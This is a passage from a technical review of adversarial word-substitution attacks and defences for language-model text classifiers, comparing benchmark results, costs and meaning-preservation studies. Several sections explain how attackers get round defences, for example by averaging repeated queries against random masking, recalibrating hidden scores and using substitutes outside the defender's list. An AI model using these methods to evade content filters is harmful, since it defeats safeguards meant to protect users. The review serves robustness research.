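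The table includes ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), Dong and colleagues' method of training on the most harmful mixtures of a word's synonyms. FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training and does not change the text at prediction time. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
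| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9 | 28.7 | 90.4 | 28.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 91.5 | 39.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 92.3 | 22.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

RanMASK lost 2.8 points of accuracy on AG News and none on IMDB, probably because the two models masked different shares of the words. The AG News model masked 90%. The IMDB model probably masked only 30%, since Li and colleagues took their settings from the original papers and Zeng and colleagues used that rate on IMDB. The lower rate also gave less protection.

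ASCC lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by 4.3 points, the most of any defence, and Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble lowered it by 1.7. Both lost less on news. Ordinary GloVe vectors do not reliably separate antonyms, so training on mixtures of neighbouring words may have blurred the difference between praise and complaint. But bad synonyms cannot be the whole explanation, because clean accuracy on AG News fell by another 0.5 to 0.9 points when Li and colleagues gave the two defences the attacker's counter-fitted synonyms.

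FreeLB++ gained accuracy on ordinary text in both datasets and did best against TextFooler in both. It builds on FreeLB, which shifts the word vectors of each training text in the direction that most increases the loss and then trains the network on the shifted text. If $\delta_t$ is the shift after $t$ steps, $g$ the gradient of the loss and $\alpha$ the length of a step, the rule is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t) \rVert}\right)$$

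where $\Pi$ shortens the shift whenever it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. Researchers usually set that limit very low, at 0.01 for example. Li and colleagues removed it and took more steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. A shift that starts at zero can then grow to $t\alpha$. With an $\alpha$ of 0.03, 30 steps reach up to 0.9, which is 90 times as far as a limit of 0.01 allows.

In a separate test on AG News, relaxing the limit from 0.01 until it had no effect raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.9%, still above that of undefended BERT. Clean accuracy was highest with five steps, while accuracy under TextFooler was highest with 30, so adversarial training also trades some clean accuracy for robustness. However, it starts from a higher clean accuracy, probably because the shifted texts serve as extra training examples.

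FreeLB++ did not lead in every test. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, it kept 41.8% accuracy, while RanMASK kept 49.5%. Huang and colleagues found that the original FreeLB was vulnerable to some word-substitution attacks on unreliable news and spam, where defences based on random deletion held up well. Li and colleagues introduced FreeLB++ in the same paper as the benchmark, which is a reason for caution. However, three of them had worked on RanMASK, so they had no obvious motive to make RanMASK look bad.

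### The dispute over random changes to the input

SAFER appears to lose almost no accuracy in the benchmark, but Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Don’t Retrain, Just Rewrite* that SAFER and Sample Shielding lose so much accuracy on ordinary text that they are ineffective as defences. They compared both with their own method, ATINTER, which rewrites each text before classification. To build it, they trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to restore the original from every intermediate version that TextFooler produced during a successful attack. The training data also paired each unaltered text with itself, so the rewriter learned to leave ordinary text unchanged.

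The table gives BERT's clean accuracy in per cent. MNLI, like SNLI, asks how two sentences relate.

| Texts | No defence | SAFER | Sample Shielding | ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| MR | 84.2 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 84.3 |
| AG News | 94.9 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 94.7 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 78.0 | 41.4 | 83.0 |

Published results for SAFER on AG News conflict. Gupta and colleagues measured a loss of 3.7 points, Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.2, and Zeng and colleagues found a gain of about 0.8, averaged over three test runs. On IMDB, SAFER with BERT has a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Clean accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy, so the loss there is at most about five points.

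The most likely reason for the disagreement is a difference in training. Gupta and colleagues class SAFER among the methods that do not retrain the classifier, whereas Zeng and colleagues describe models trained with SAFER. Ye and colleagues may have encouraged the first reading by stressing that SAFER needs only a model's outputs and works with any pretrained model. That is true of the certificate, but a classifier that was not trained on randomly swapped synonyms will make more mistakes on them. Text-RS lost accuracy for the same reason when noise was added only at prediction time.

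Gupta and colleagues also reduced SAFER's number of candidates from 100 to 30 because the full version was too slow, but this change is unlikely to explain a loss of several points. Their own results are also uneven. SAFER lost 3.1 points on SST-2 but gained 1.3 on MR, although both datasets consist of single sentences from film reviews.

The case against Sample Shielding is stronger. It keeps 30% of the words and does not retrain the classifier. RanMASK at 70% masking keeps the same share but trains the classifier on masked text, so it is a useful comparison, even though the base models differ. On AG News, Sample Shielding lost 4.1 points, while RanMASK's accuracy of 94.5% was about the same as undefended RoBERTa's. On SST-2, Sample Shielding lost 15.6 points and RanMASK about 11. Training on masked text seems to recover the whole loss on news but only part of it on review sentences, where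 the missing words often determined the label.

Rusert and Srinivasan's original results also imply a substantial loss of accuracy on news. For BERT on AG News, the informed TextFooler attack's success rate was 8% with the shielded classifier as the baseline and 18% with the unshielded one. The shielded accuracy must therefore have been about 0.82/0.92, or 89%, of the unshielded accuracy, a loss of roughly ten points, though the informed test used only 100 texts.

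The robustness measure that Gupta and colleagues use partly hides the accuracy lost on ordinary text. Their "adversarial accuracy" is 100% minus the attack success rate, which ignores texts that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. On MNLI under TextFooler, Sample Shielding scores 17.5% and ATINTER 16.1%. Multiplying these scores by clean accuracy gives the share of all texts still classified correctly under attack. That share is 7.2% for Sample Shielding and 13.4% for ATINTER, which reverses their order.

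Altering only suspicious texts can reduce the loss of accuracy. ADFAR, a 2021 method, looks for signs of an attack and randomises only the texts it flags. Its developers reported no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues measured losses of 1.8 to 5.4 points, but they had to adapt the program for two of the four datasets.

Replacing words with arbitrary ones lowers accuracy far more than swapping synonyms or masking, but the size of the loss depends on where the replacements are. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* compares two cases for a safety filter that takes text and images together. The table gives the filter's accuracy in per cent, with no noise added to the image. In the last row, the text noise affects only a suffix added after the user's prompt.

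| Where the noise falls | No words replaced | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 100 | 75.71 | 32.38 | 3.81 |
| Added suffix only | 100 | 100 | 94.85 | 88.84 |

The starting value is 100% because the researchers kept only pairs that the filter had already marked as unsafe. They also chose pairs in which neither the text nor the image was unsafe alone, so changing one or two words was often enough to make a pair harmless. A filter that then answers "safe" may be right about the altered prompt. These figures are therefore a poor guide to topic classification, but they show how badly random replacement can fail when a label depends on exact wording.

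### Defences that leave the text alone

Wang and Lin compared seven existing defences and a new one, none of which changes the text at prediction time. They left out methods that need a synonym list and did not test SAFER or RanMASK. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 in per cent.

| Defence | BERT, clean | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54 | 6.59 | 93.79 | 7.80 |
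| FreeLB | 91.98 | 8.57 | 95.11 | 6.43 |
| Label smoothing | 91.76 | 12.25 | 94.34 | 11.64 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76 | 43.27 | 94.78 | 48.93 |

None of these defences lowered clean accuracy, but FreeLB gave almost no protection. This does not contradict the benchmark's result for FreeLB++, because the two tests differed. Wang and Lin used five steps of 0.03 from a starting shift of 0.05, which limited shifts to about 0.2, whereas 30 such steps would allow shifts of up to 0.9. They also ran TextFooler with its default settings, without the benchmark's limits on the attacker.

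Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. TTSO++, the new method, divides the network's raw scores by a temperature $T$ during training, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, $H(p)$ lies between 0 and 0.69, so $T$ varies only from 10 to 10.35.

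Wang and Lin attribute the large gain under attack to better calibrated confidence, but some of it may come from hiding the scores, as it does with voting. To reach 95% confidence in training, the network needs a difference of about 30 between its two raw scores, because the method divides them by 10 before computing the probability. The underlying technique is called training-time temperature scaling, which suggests that the division stops after training. If so, the same difference gives a probability within $10^{-13}$ of 1, which leaves TextFooler with little information about which words matter.

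A small loss of accuracy can also be hard to detect. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) added 761 altered texts to a classifier's 2,818 training examples, in several versions that included character noise. Clean accuracy was 0.0 to 1.9 points lower than that of a control given the same number of unaltered extra examples. All the 95% intervals for the difference included zero, but the widest ran from −4.6 to +0.5, so a loss of several points remains possible.

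### Errors added and errors prevented

Whether a defence is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary text depends on how many texts are attacked. Suppose 10,000 news items arrive and 1% of them are the final texts produced by an attack. The table applies the benchmark's AG News figures to the 9,900 ordinary items and the 100 attacked ones.

| Defence | Errors on ordinary items | Errors on attacked items | Total |
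|---|---|---|---|
| None | 544 | 81 | 625 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 604 | 71 | 675 |
| ASCC | 762 | 72 | 834 |
| SAFER | 564 | 68 | 632 |
| RanMASK | 822 | 62 | 884 |
| FreeLB++ | 485 | 49 | 534 |

RanMASK prevents 19 errors on attacked items and adds 277 on ordinary ones. It would be worth using if a successful attack did at least 15 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That is plausible for a fraud filter but not for sorting news.

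If a defence loses $c$ points of clean accuracy and gains $g$ points under attack, it reduces the total number of errors only when the attacked share of the stream exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

On AG News, RanMASK reduces total errors when more than 2.8/(2.8 + 18.8), or 13%, of items are attacked. The threshold is 19% for ASCC, 6% for Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble and 1.6% for SAFER. On IMDB, RanMASK reduces errors at any share of attacked items, because it cost no clean accuracy there. ATINTER also reduces errors when 1% of items are attacked. Based on Gupta and colleagues' figures for AG News, it would then add about 20 errors on ordinary items and prevent about 52 on attacked ones.

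### The computing bill

The benchmark's version of RanMASK classified 100 masked copies of each news item, so 10,000 items required a million classifier calls. The copies are as long as the original, so the computation also grows 100-fold. If one call takes 5 milliseconds, classifying all the items takes 83 minutes instead of 50 seconds on the same machine. The defence prevented 19 errors on attacked items and needed 990,000 extra calls, or about 52,000 per error prevented. The IMDB version used 16 copies and so needs fewer calls, 160,000 for 10,000 reviews.

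Certifying a label takes much more computation than choosing one. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 5,000 to certify it, which would require 60 million calls for the stream of 10,000 inputs. The 2026 safety filter is a much larger model, and certifying one input with 10,000 samples took about 500 seconds on an H100, a processor built for AI work. At that speed, 10,000 inputs would take one processor 58 days. A simplified version for text alone took 44 seconds per input.

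Rewriting falls between these extremes in speed. Gupta and colleagues measured 95 milliseconds per text for ATINTER, a rewriting defence, and 22 for SHIELD, which retrains part of the classifier. SAFER was the slowest method they tested.

Adversarial training takes extra time only once, during training, and each new text still needs a single classifier call. Wang and Lin found that five-step FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training, while TTSO++ took only 1.1 times as long. If the extra time grows in proportion to the number of steps, FreeLB++, which uses 30 steps, would take roughly 8 to 14 times as long as ordinary training.

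A defence that makes copies of each text must also classify copies of every query an attacker sends. In the benchmark, TextFooler sent RanMASK an average of 583 queries per news item, compared with 317 for undefended BERT. An attacker who prepared the 100 attack texts on the live system would send about 58,000 queries, nearly six times the number of texts in the stream, and the operator would have to run 5.8 million classifier calls to answer them.

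## Which attacks still succeed

FreeLB++, the best defence in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, misclassified almost half of the news items under TextFooler. The failures have several causes, some of which don't show up when a defence is tested only against the attacks its developers anticipated.

### Substitutes outside the defender's list

SAFER, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble and ASCC all train on a list of synonyms, and their developers usually gave the attacker the same list. Li and colleagues tested attacks on AG News both with and without this shared list. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack in per cent.

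| Defence | TextFooler, shared synonyms | TextFooler, separate synonyms | TextBugger, shared synonyms | TextBugger, separate synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. SAFER's gain over that baseline falls from 27.5 points to 12.7 when it uses its own synonym list instead of the attacker's. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble loses nearly two thirds of its gain and ASCC more than half. The defenders' list came from ordinary GloVe vectors, so a defender with better vectors might lose less. But no defender can choose the attacker's synonyms, and Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report the result with separate lists.

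The same weakness appears in the defence by Enhos and colleagues, which uses a dictionary of harmful substitutions to reverse them. They built the dictionary with TextFooler's synonyms. On IMDB, the defended classifier reached an F1 score of 97.4 on texts altered by TextFooler but only 88.4 on texts altered by PWWS, which uses WordNet. The defence undid 22.1% of the attackers' substitutions. When it changed a substituted word, it restored the exact original 78.7% of the time.

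Substitutes suggested by a language model are even harder to list in advance. Chiang and Lee examined BERT's 30 most likely substitutes for words in news items. On average, 0.44 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms of the original word, in any of its senses, when that word was hidden from BERT, and 0.72 when it was visible. A defender who merged every set of WordNet synonyms would cover about 2% of these candidates. The candidates also change with the sentence, so a list that covered them all would have to treat a large part of the vocabulary as interchangeable.

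BERT-Attack's substitutes also don't stand out as rare words. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the AG News training texts. For TextFooler, the median fell from 736 occurrences for the original words to 18 for the replacements, which gives a frequency-based detector a clear signal. For BERT-Attack, it fell only from 585 to 344.

Defences still offer some protection when the attacker uses substitutes from outside the list. In the benchmark, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble scored 15.2 points higher than undefended BERT under BERT-Attack, and SAFER scored 12.1 points higher. Training on many variants of a text probably makes the classifier depend less on any single word, including words that the attacker replaces with unlisted substitutes.

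Misspellings get past a synonym list because no thesaurus contains them. Zeng and colleagues give the example of "football" written as "fo0tba1l". Even replacing just one letter with another gives 200 misspellings of an eight-letter word. An encoder that maps synonyms to a shared code has no code for "fo0tba1l", and BERT splits the string into fragments whose vectors have little to do with sport. Masking works better because it can hide a misspelled word as easily as any other.

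### Votes that hide the attacker's progress

As with RSMI, defences that classify many altered copies of a text seem much more robust when they decide by vote than when they average the copies' scores. The table gives percentage accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, from two papers that share several authors.

| Defence | Li and colleagues, averaged scores | Li and colleagues, vote | Zeng and colleagues, averaged scores | Zeng and colleagues, vote |
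|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 21.5 | 68.6 | 13.2 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 37.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 51.9 |

The two papers report identical vote results for SAFER and for RanMASK at 5% masking, including the attack success rates, so the results probably come from the same runs. SAFER had access to the attacker's synonyms in those runs, but not when it scored 31.8%. The benchmark's 46.8-point gap for SAFER therefore reflects both the vote and access to the synonyms. In the cleaner comparison from Zeng and colleagues, the vote adds 52.5 points for SAFER and 55.4 for RanMASK at 5%.

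An invented example shows how a vote can have such an effect. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 in all 100 copies of a news item. One swap lowers it to 0.85 in every copy, a second to 0.70 and a third to 0.45. The averaged score falls with each swap, but the vote stays at 100 to 0 after the first two. TextFooler keeps a swap only if it lowers the score, so when given only the vote, it abandons the first word and never reaches the third swap, which would have reversed the vote.

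Zeng and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the votes were split, and SAFER averaged 0.006 when TextFooler began its attack. With 100 copies, a single dissenting vote gives an entropy of 0.056, so that average would mean all the copies agreed on about nine texts in ten. RanMASK averaged 0.025 at 5% masking and 0.587 at 90%, where the copies disagree far more and the attacker can learn more from the vote.

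RanMASK's result at 5% masking is the most suspicious. This version hides about two words of a 44-word news item and can certify almost nothing, yet with a vote it beats the version that hides 40 words. Accuracy with a vote fell steeply as the masking rate rose from 5% to 30%, whereas accuracy with averaged scores generally rose with the masking rate. If light masking really made the classifier steadier, the benefit should have appeared with both.

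A label-only attack, which does not rely on gradual drops in the score, would show how much of the vote's benefit is real. If SAFER with a vote still kept close to 78% accuracy, the vote would be protecting the decision itself, whereas a drop towards 26% would mean that it had only made successful attacks harder to find. Neither paper includes this test. Zeng and colleagues state that SAFER's robustness drops significantly against attacks that change more than one word at a time, as the example would lead us to expect.

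Both papers recommend averaged scores for research and expect votes to help in deployed systems. That is reasonable where attackers rely on scores, but less reassuring for a service that already returns only a label, since its attackers have to use label-only methods anyway.

### Extreme confidence and the illusion of robustness

A classifier can hide its scores without any vote. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, took a DeBERTa model trained on the MR film-review sentences and changed only the temperature $T$ in its last step:

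$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

Here $l_c$ is the raw score of class $c$. Dividing all the raw scores by the same positive temperature $T$ never changes which is largest, so the model gives every text the same label. But a low temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose a swap narrows the gap between two raw scores from 4 to 3. At $T = 1$, the probability of the leading class falls from 0.982 to 0.953. At $T = 0.1$, the gaps become 40 and 30, and ordinary single precision rounds both probabilities to exactly 1, so the attacker sees no effect from the swap.

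Rescaling the model raised its measured accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35%, although every text that fooled the original model would also have fooled the rescaled one.

An attacker with access to the raw scores can reverse the trick. Raina and colleagues used labelled texts to find the temperature at which the model's confidence best matched its accuracy, then ran the attack on the recalibrated scores. When they gave the finished texts to the unmodified model, its accuracy returned to 17.82%.

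Developers can create the same illusion by accident. Some training procedures rescale each gradient to a standard length, which can lead a model to give confidence scores near 100% for every answer, probably because the updates stay large after the model has learned the correct labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attacker recalibrates the scores. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that includes this rescaling.

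| Model | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered on purpose | 54.35 → 17.82 | 59.29 → 20.45 |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 47.22 → 18.79 | 53.03 → 21.36 |
| ASCC with rescaled gradients | 54.32 → 15.13 | 63.99 → 23.50 |
| DDi-AT | 56.54 → 18.36 | 61.07 → 23.08 |

The ASCC result matters most here because ASCC is one of the defences that train on mixtures of synonyms. Without the rescaled gradients, it scored 15.13% under TextFooler, slightly less than the undefended model. Rescaling more than tripled that accuracy, and a researcher who had added it for unrelated reasons might well have attributed the gain to the synonym mixtures.

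Raising the temperature during training, as TTSO++ does, modestly improves accuracy under attack. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83% after recalibration, compared with 18.79% for the same training at the normal temperature. Clean accuracy fell by about a point. The models and settings differ from those in Wang and Lin's test of TTSO++, but a recalibrated attack might remove much of the gain they reported.

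### Attackers who plan for the defence

As with AdvFooler's noise, an attacker can reduce the effect of random masks by repeating each query and averaging the answers. Suppose a swap lowers the correct label's share among all possible masked copies from 95% to 93%. With 100 copies per query, the measured difference has a standard error of 3.4 points, which is too large to reveal the two-point drop. After 11 queries for each version of the text, the standard error falls to about one point and the drop becomes detectable. Repeating each query 11 times would increase TextFooler's 583 queries per news item against RanMASK to about 6,400, and the operator would have to classify about 640,000 masked copies.

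Averaging removes only the random part of the defence. If the classifier is stable around a text, the attacker can measure the score precisely, but the score hardly changes. Averaging also cannot recover information hidden by a unanimous vote, so a thorough test needs label-only attacks as well. The informed attackers in the Sample Shielding tests used neither averaging nor label-only attacks.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their results. Their defence trains BERT on texts with random synonym swaps. At prediction time, it makes eight copies of each text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random neighbours, leaving out common function words, and adds up the raw scores. On AG News, the training reduced TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37%, and the copies reduced it further to 3.93%. But the last figure comes from texts that had fooled the model without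 the copies. The researchers write that an attacker would in practice face the whole system, and that its resistance to such an attack has not been tested. They expect it to resist because the attacker would have trouble finding the right words, but LMAg lost about two thirds of its gain in that kind of test.

By contrast, an attack text is easy to repair once it is finished. When Hauser and colleagues masked 5% of the tokens at random, 63% of the attacked news items returned to the correct label. Masking 30% restored only 50% of them and reduced accuracy on clean text to 76.25%.

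Defences from 2026 still tend to assume an attacker who doesn't know about them. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. The detector masks the most suspicious words, measures how much the classifier's confidence in its original answer changes, and flags the text as attacked if the change is large. It needs only two queries to the classifier and no examples of attacks. The paper's threat model covers attackers who see confidence scores and use existing methods such as TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, but it does not mention attackers who choose substitutes that the detector would score as natural.

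*Antares-Smaug*, a 2026 study by Intel researchers, found that a text sanitiser cut the attacks it was built from by 72%. The sanitiser cut unseen attacks, which added sentences instead of swapping synonyms, by only 27%.

Attackers can also prepare most of an attack in advance on a different model. Enhos and colleagues built one version of their substitution dictionary by attacking a model similar to the target. Using this dictionary, their attack succeeded in 99.29% of cases and needed 30.01 queries on average, almost matching the results from a dictionary built on the target. The advantage shrinks when the models are less alike, because the most harmful substitutes for a word differed between BERT and older kinds of network.

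### More words to attack

A long text gives an attacker more words to try replacing. If one word in 50 has a substitute that would mislead the classifier, a 20-word sentence contains such a word about 33% of the time and a 208-word review about 98% of the time. The benchmark also allowed nearly five times as many queries for an average review as for an average news item. Nine of its 11 defences kept less accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB than on AG News.

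But film reviews and news items differ in more than length, so results within a single dataset are better evidence. Zeng and colleagues grouped theirs by word count. On SST-2, undefended RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was about 12% on sentences of up to ten words, 2.5–3% on sentences of 11 to 30 words and 0% on longer ones. On AG News, it was 10.5–13% on items of up to 50 words and 26.5% on longer ones.

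Longer sentences therefore help the attacker when they add words the attacker can change without adding evidence for the correct label. RanMASK kept 12% to 15% accuracy under attack on SST-2 at every length, so its advantage over the undefended model was largest on long sentences, where the undefended model failed completely.

### Whether the attacked texts keep their meaning

When an attack changes a classifier's answer, the new answer is a mistake only if the correct label has stayed the same. If the attack turns praise into a complaint, the classifier should change its answer. Jin and colleagues wrote that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a similar claim about the genetic attack.

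Later studies disputed these claims. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the threshold at 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". It is hard to call the classifier's switch from positive to negative an error in that case. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that most of the attacks it examined produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

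Hauser and colleagues showed people 100 substitutions from each of four attacks, with some of the surrounding text, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each change preserved the meaning. They counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
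| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

They then estimated how many whole attacks were valid. If $q$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that change $i$ words, the estimate is

$$P(\text{valid attack}) = \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With a $q$ of 0.24, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two and about 1% if it changes three. Many attacks change more than three words, and the paper estimates that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's are valid. It therefore concludes that 96–99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

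The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, partly because several valid substitutions may add up to an invalid attack. But valid substitutions may cluster in the same texts, which would make the estimate too low. Suppose that every attack changes three words, and that half of the attacked texts contain only valid substitutions and the other half only invalid ones. Then $q$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 12.5%, although 50% of the attacks are valid.

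Their standard is also stricter than a defender needs, because it rejects a text if a single word has changed its meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked readers about the overall sentiment instead. Crowd workers and four programs tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier by changing individual words in the same 170 film reviews, and other people then rated the results. The table gives the share of reviews that fooled the classifier and, among those, the share that kept their original sentiment.

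| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% |

People did worse than every program at preserving the sentiment, even though the researchers had told them to preserve it. They needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 per successful review that kept its sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler. The percentages in the last column may be slightly too high because the researchers left out texts with an average rating exactly in the middle of the scale.

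A substitution can change the meaning of a review without changing its sentiment. In one of the reviews, a complaint about big-name stars in a bad film, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The two words are close to opposites, but readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment rating because the rest of the text was clearly negative. The classifier wrongly called it positive. Enhos and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2025. Five English teachers labelled 100 attacked reviews and, on average, gave 95.6 of them their original label, although they rated similarity to the original at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called the texts clunky or unnatural.

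The sentiment test is usually the relevant one for a content filter, because a spammer doesn't mind an awkward sentence as long as readers get the message. The meaning test matters more for claims about how well a model understands language, and for very short texts, where changing one word can reverse the correct label.

Attacks still succeed at times under much stricter rules. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning had survived, and added a grammar checker. Success rates against BERT fell sharply:

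| Texts | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

One of the attacks that still succeeded changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a sentence that recommends buying the soundtrack instead, an edit that would not lead any reader to change the label.

Hauser and colleagues found attack success rates of 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp under the tightest limits they tried. Much of the drop came from comparing each new version of a text with the original. TextFooler had compared it with the previous version, so small permitted changes could add up to a large one. This change alone, at the same threshold, cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85% to 25%.

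The success rate of valid attacks could be higher than these figures, because strict thresholds also reject some substitutions that people accept, and a more thorough search finds more successes. The genetic attack's search method raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 12.0%, but it needed about 160 times as many queries.

Synonym training still helps under the strict limits. In tests by Hauser and colleagues, it reduced the attack success rate from 7.5% to 4.5% on AG News and from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp, without using altered copies of the text at prediction time. The attacks targeted the trained model itself, so the gain does not depend on correcting attack texts made for another model.

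### Large language models as classifiers

Most of these results come from BERT and its relatives. Raina and colleagues tested only such models, and in 2025 Enhos and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained on 1,000 reviews. The attacks described earlier on Vicuna and a small version of GPT-4o show that larger models with broad training were also vulnerable, but both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their failure rates may not apply to current ones.

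The dispute over whether substitutions preserve meaning also applies to these figures. The attack on GPT-4o changed about a fifth of the words, or four in a 20-word sentence. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's substitutions had a 24% chance of keeping their meaning. If the same chance applied independently to each substitution here, about 1 in 300 such sentences would pass their test. More might pass a test of sentiment alone, but a single sentence has much less context than a film review to offset a misleading word.
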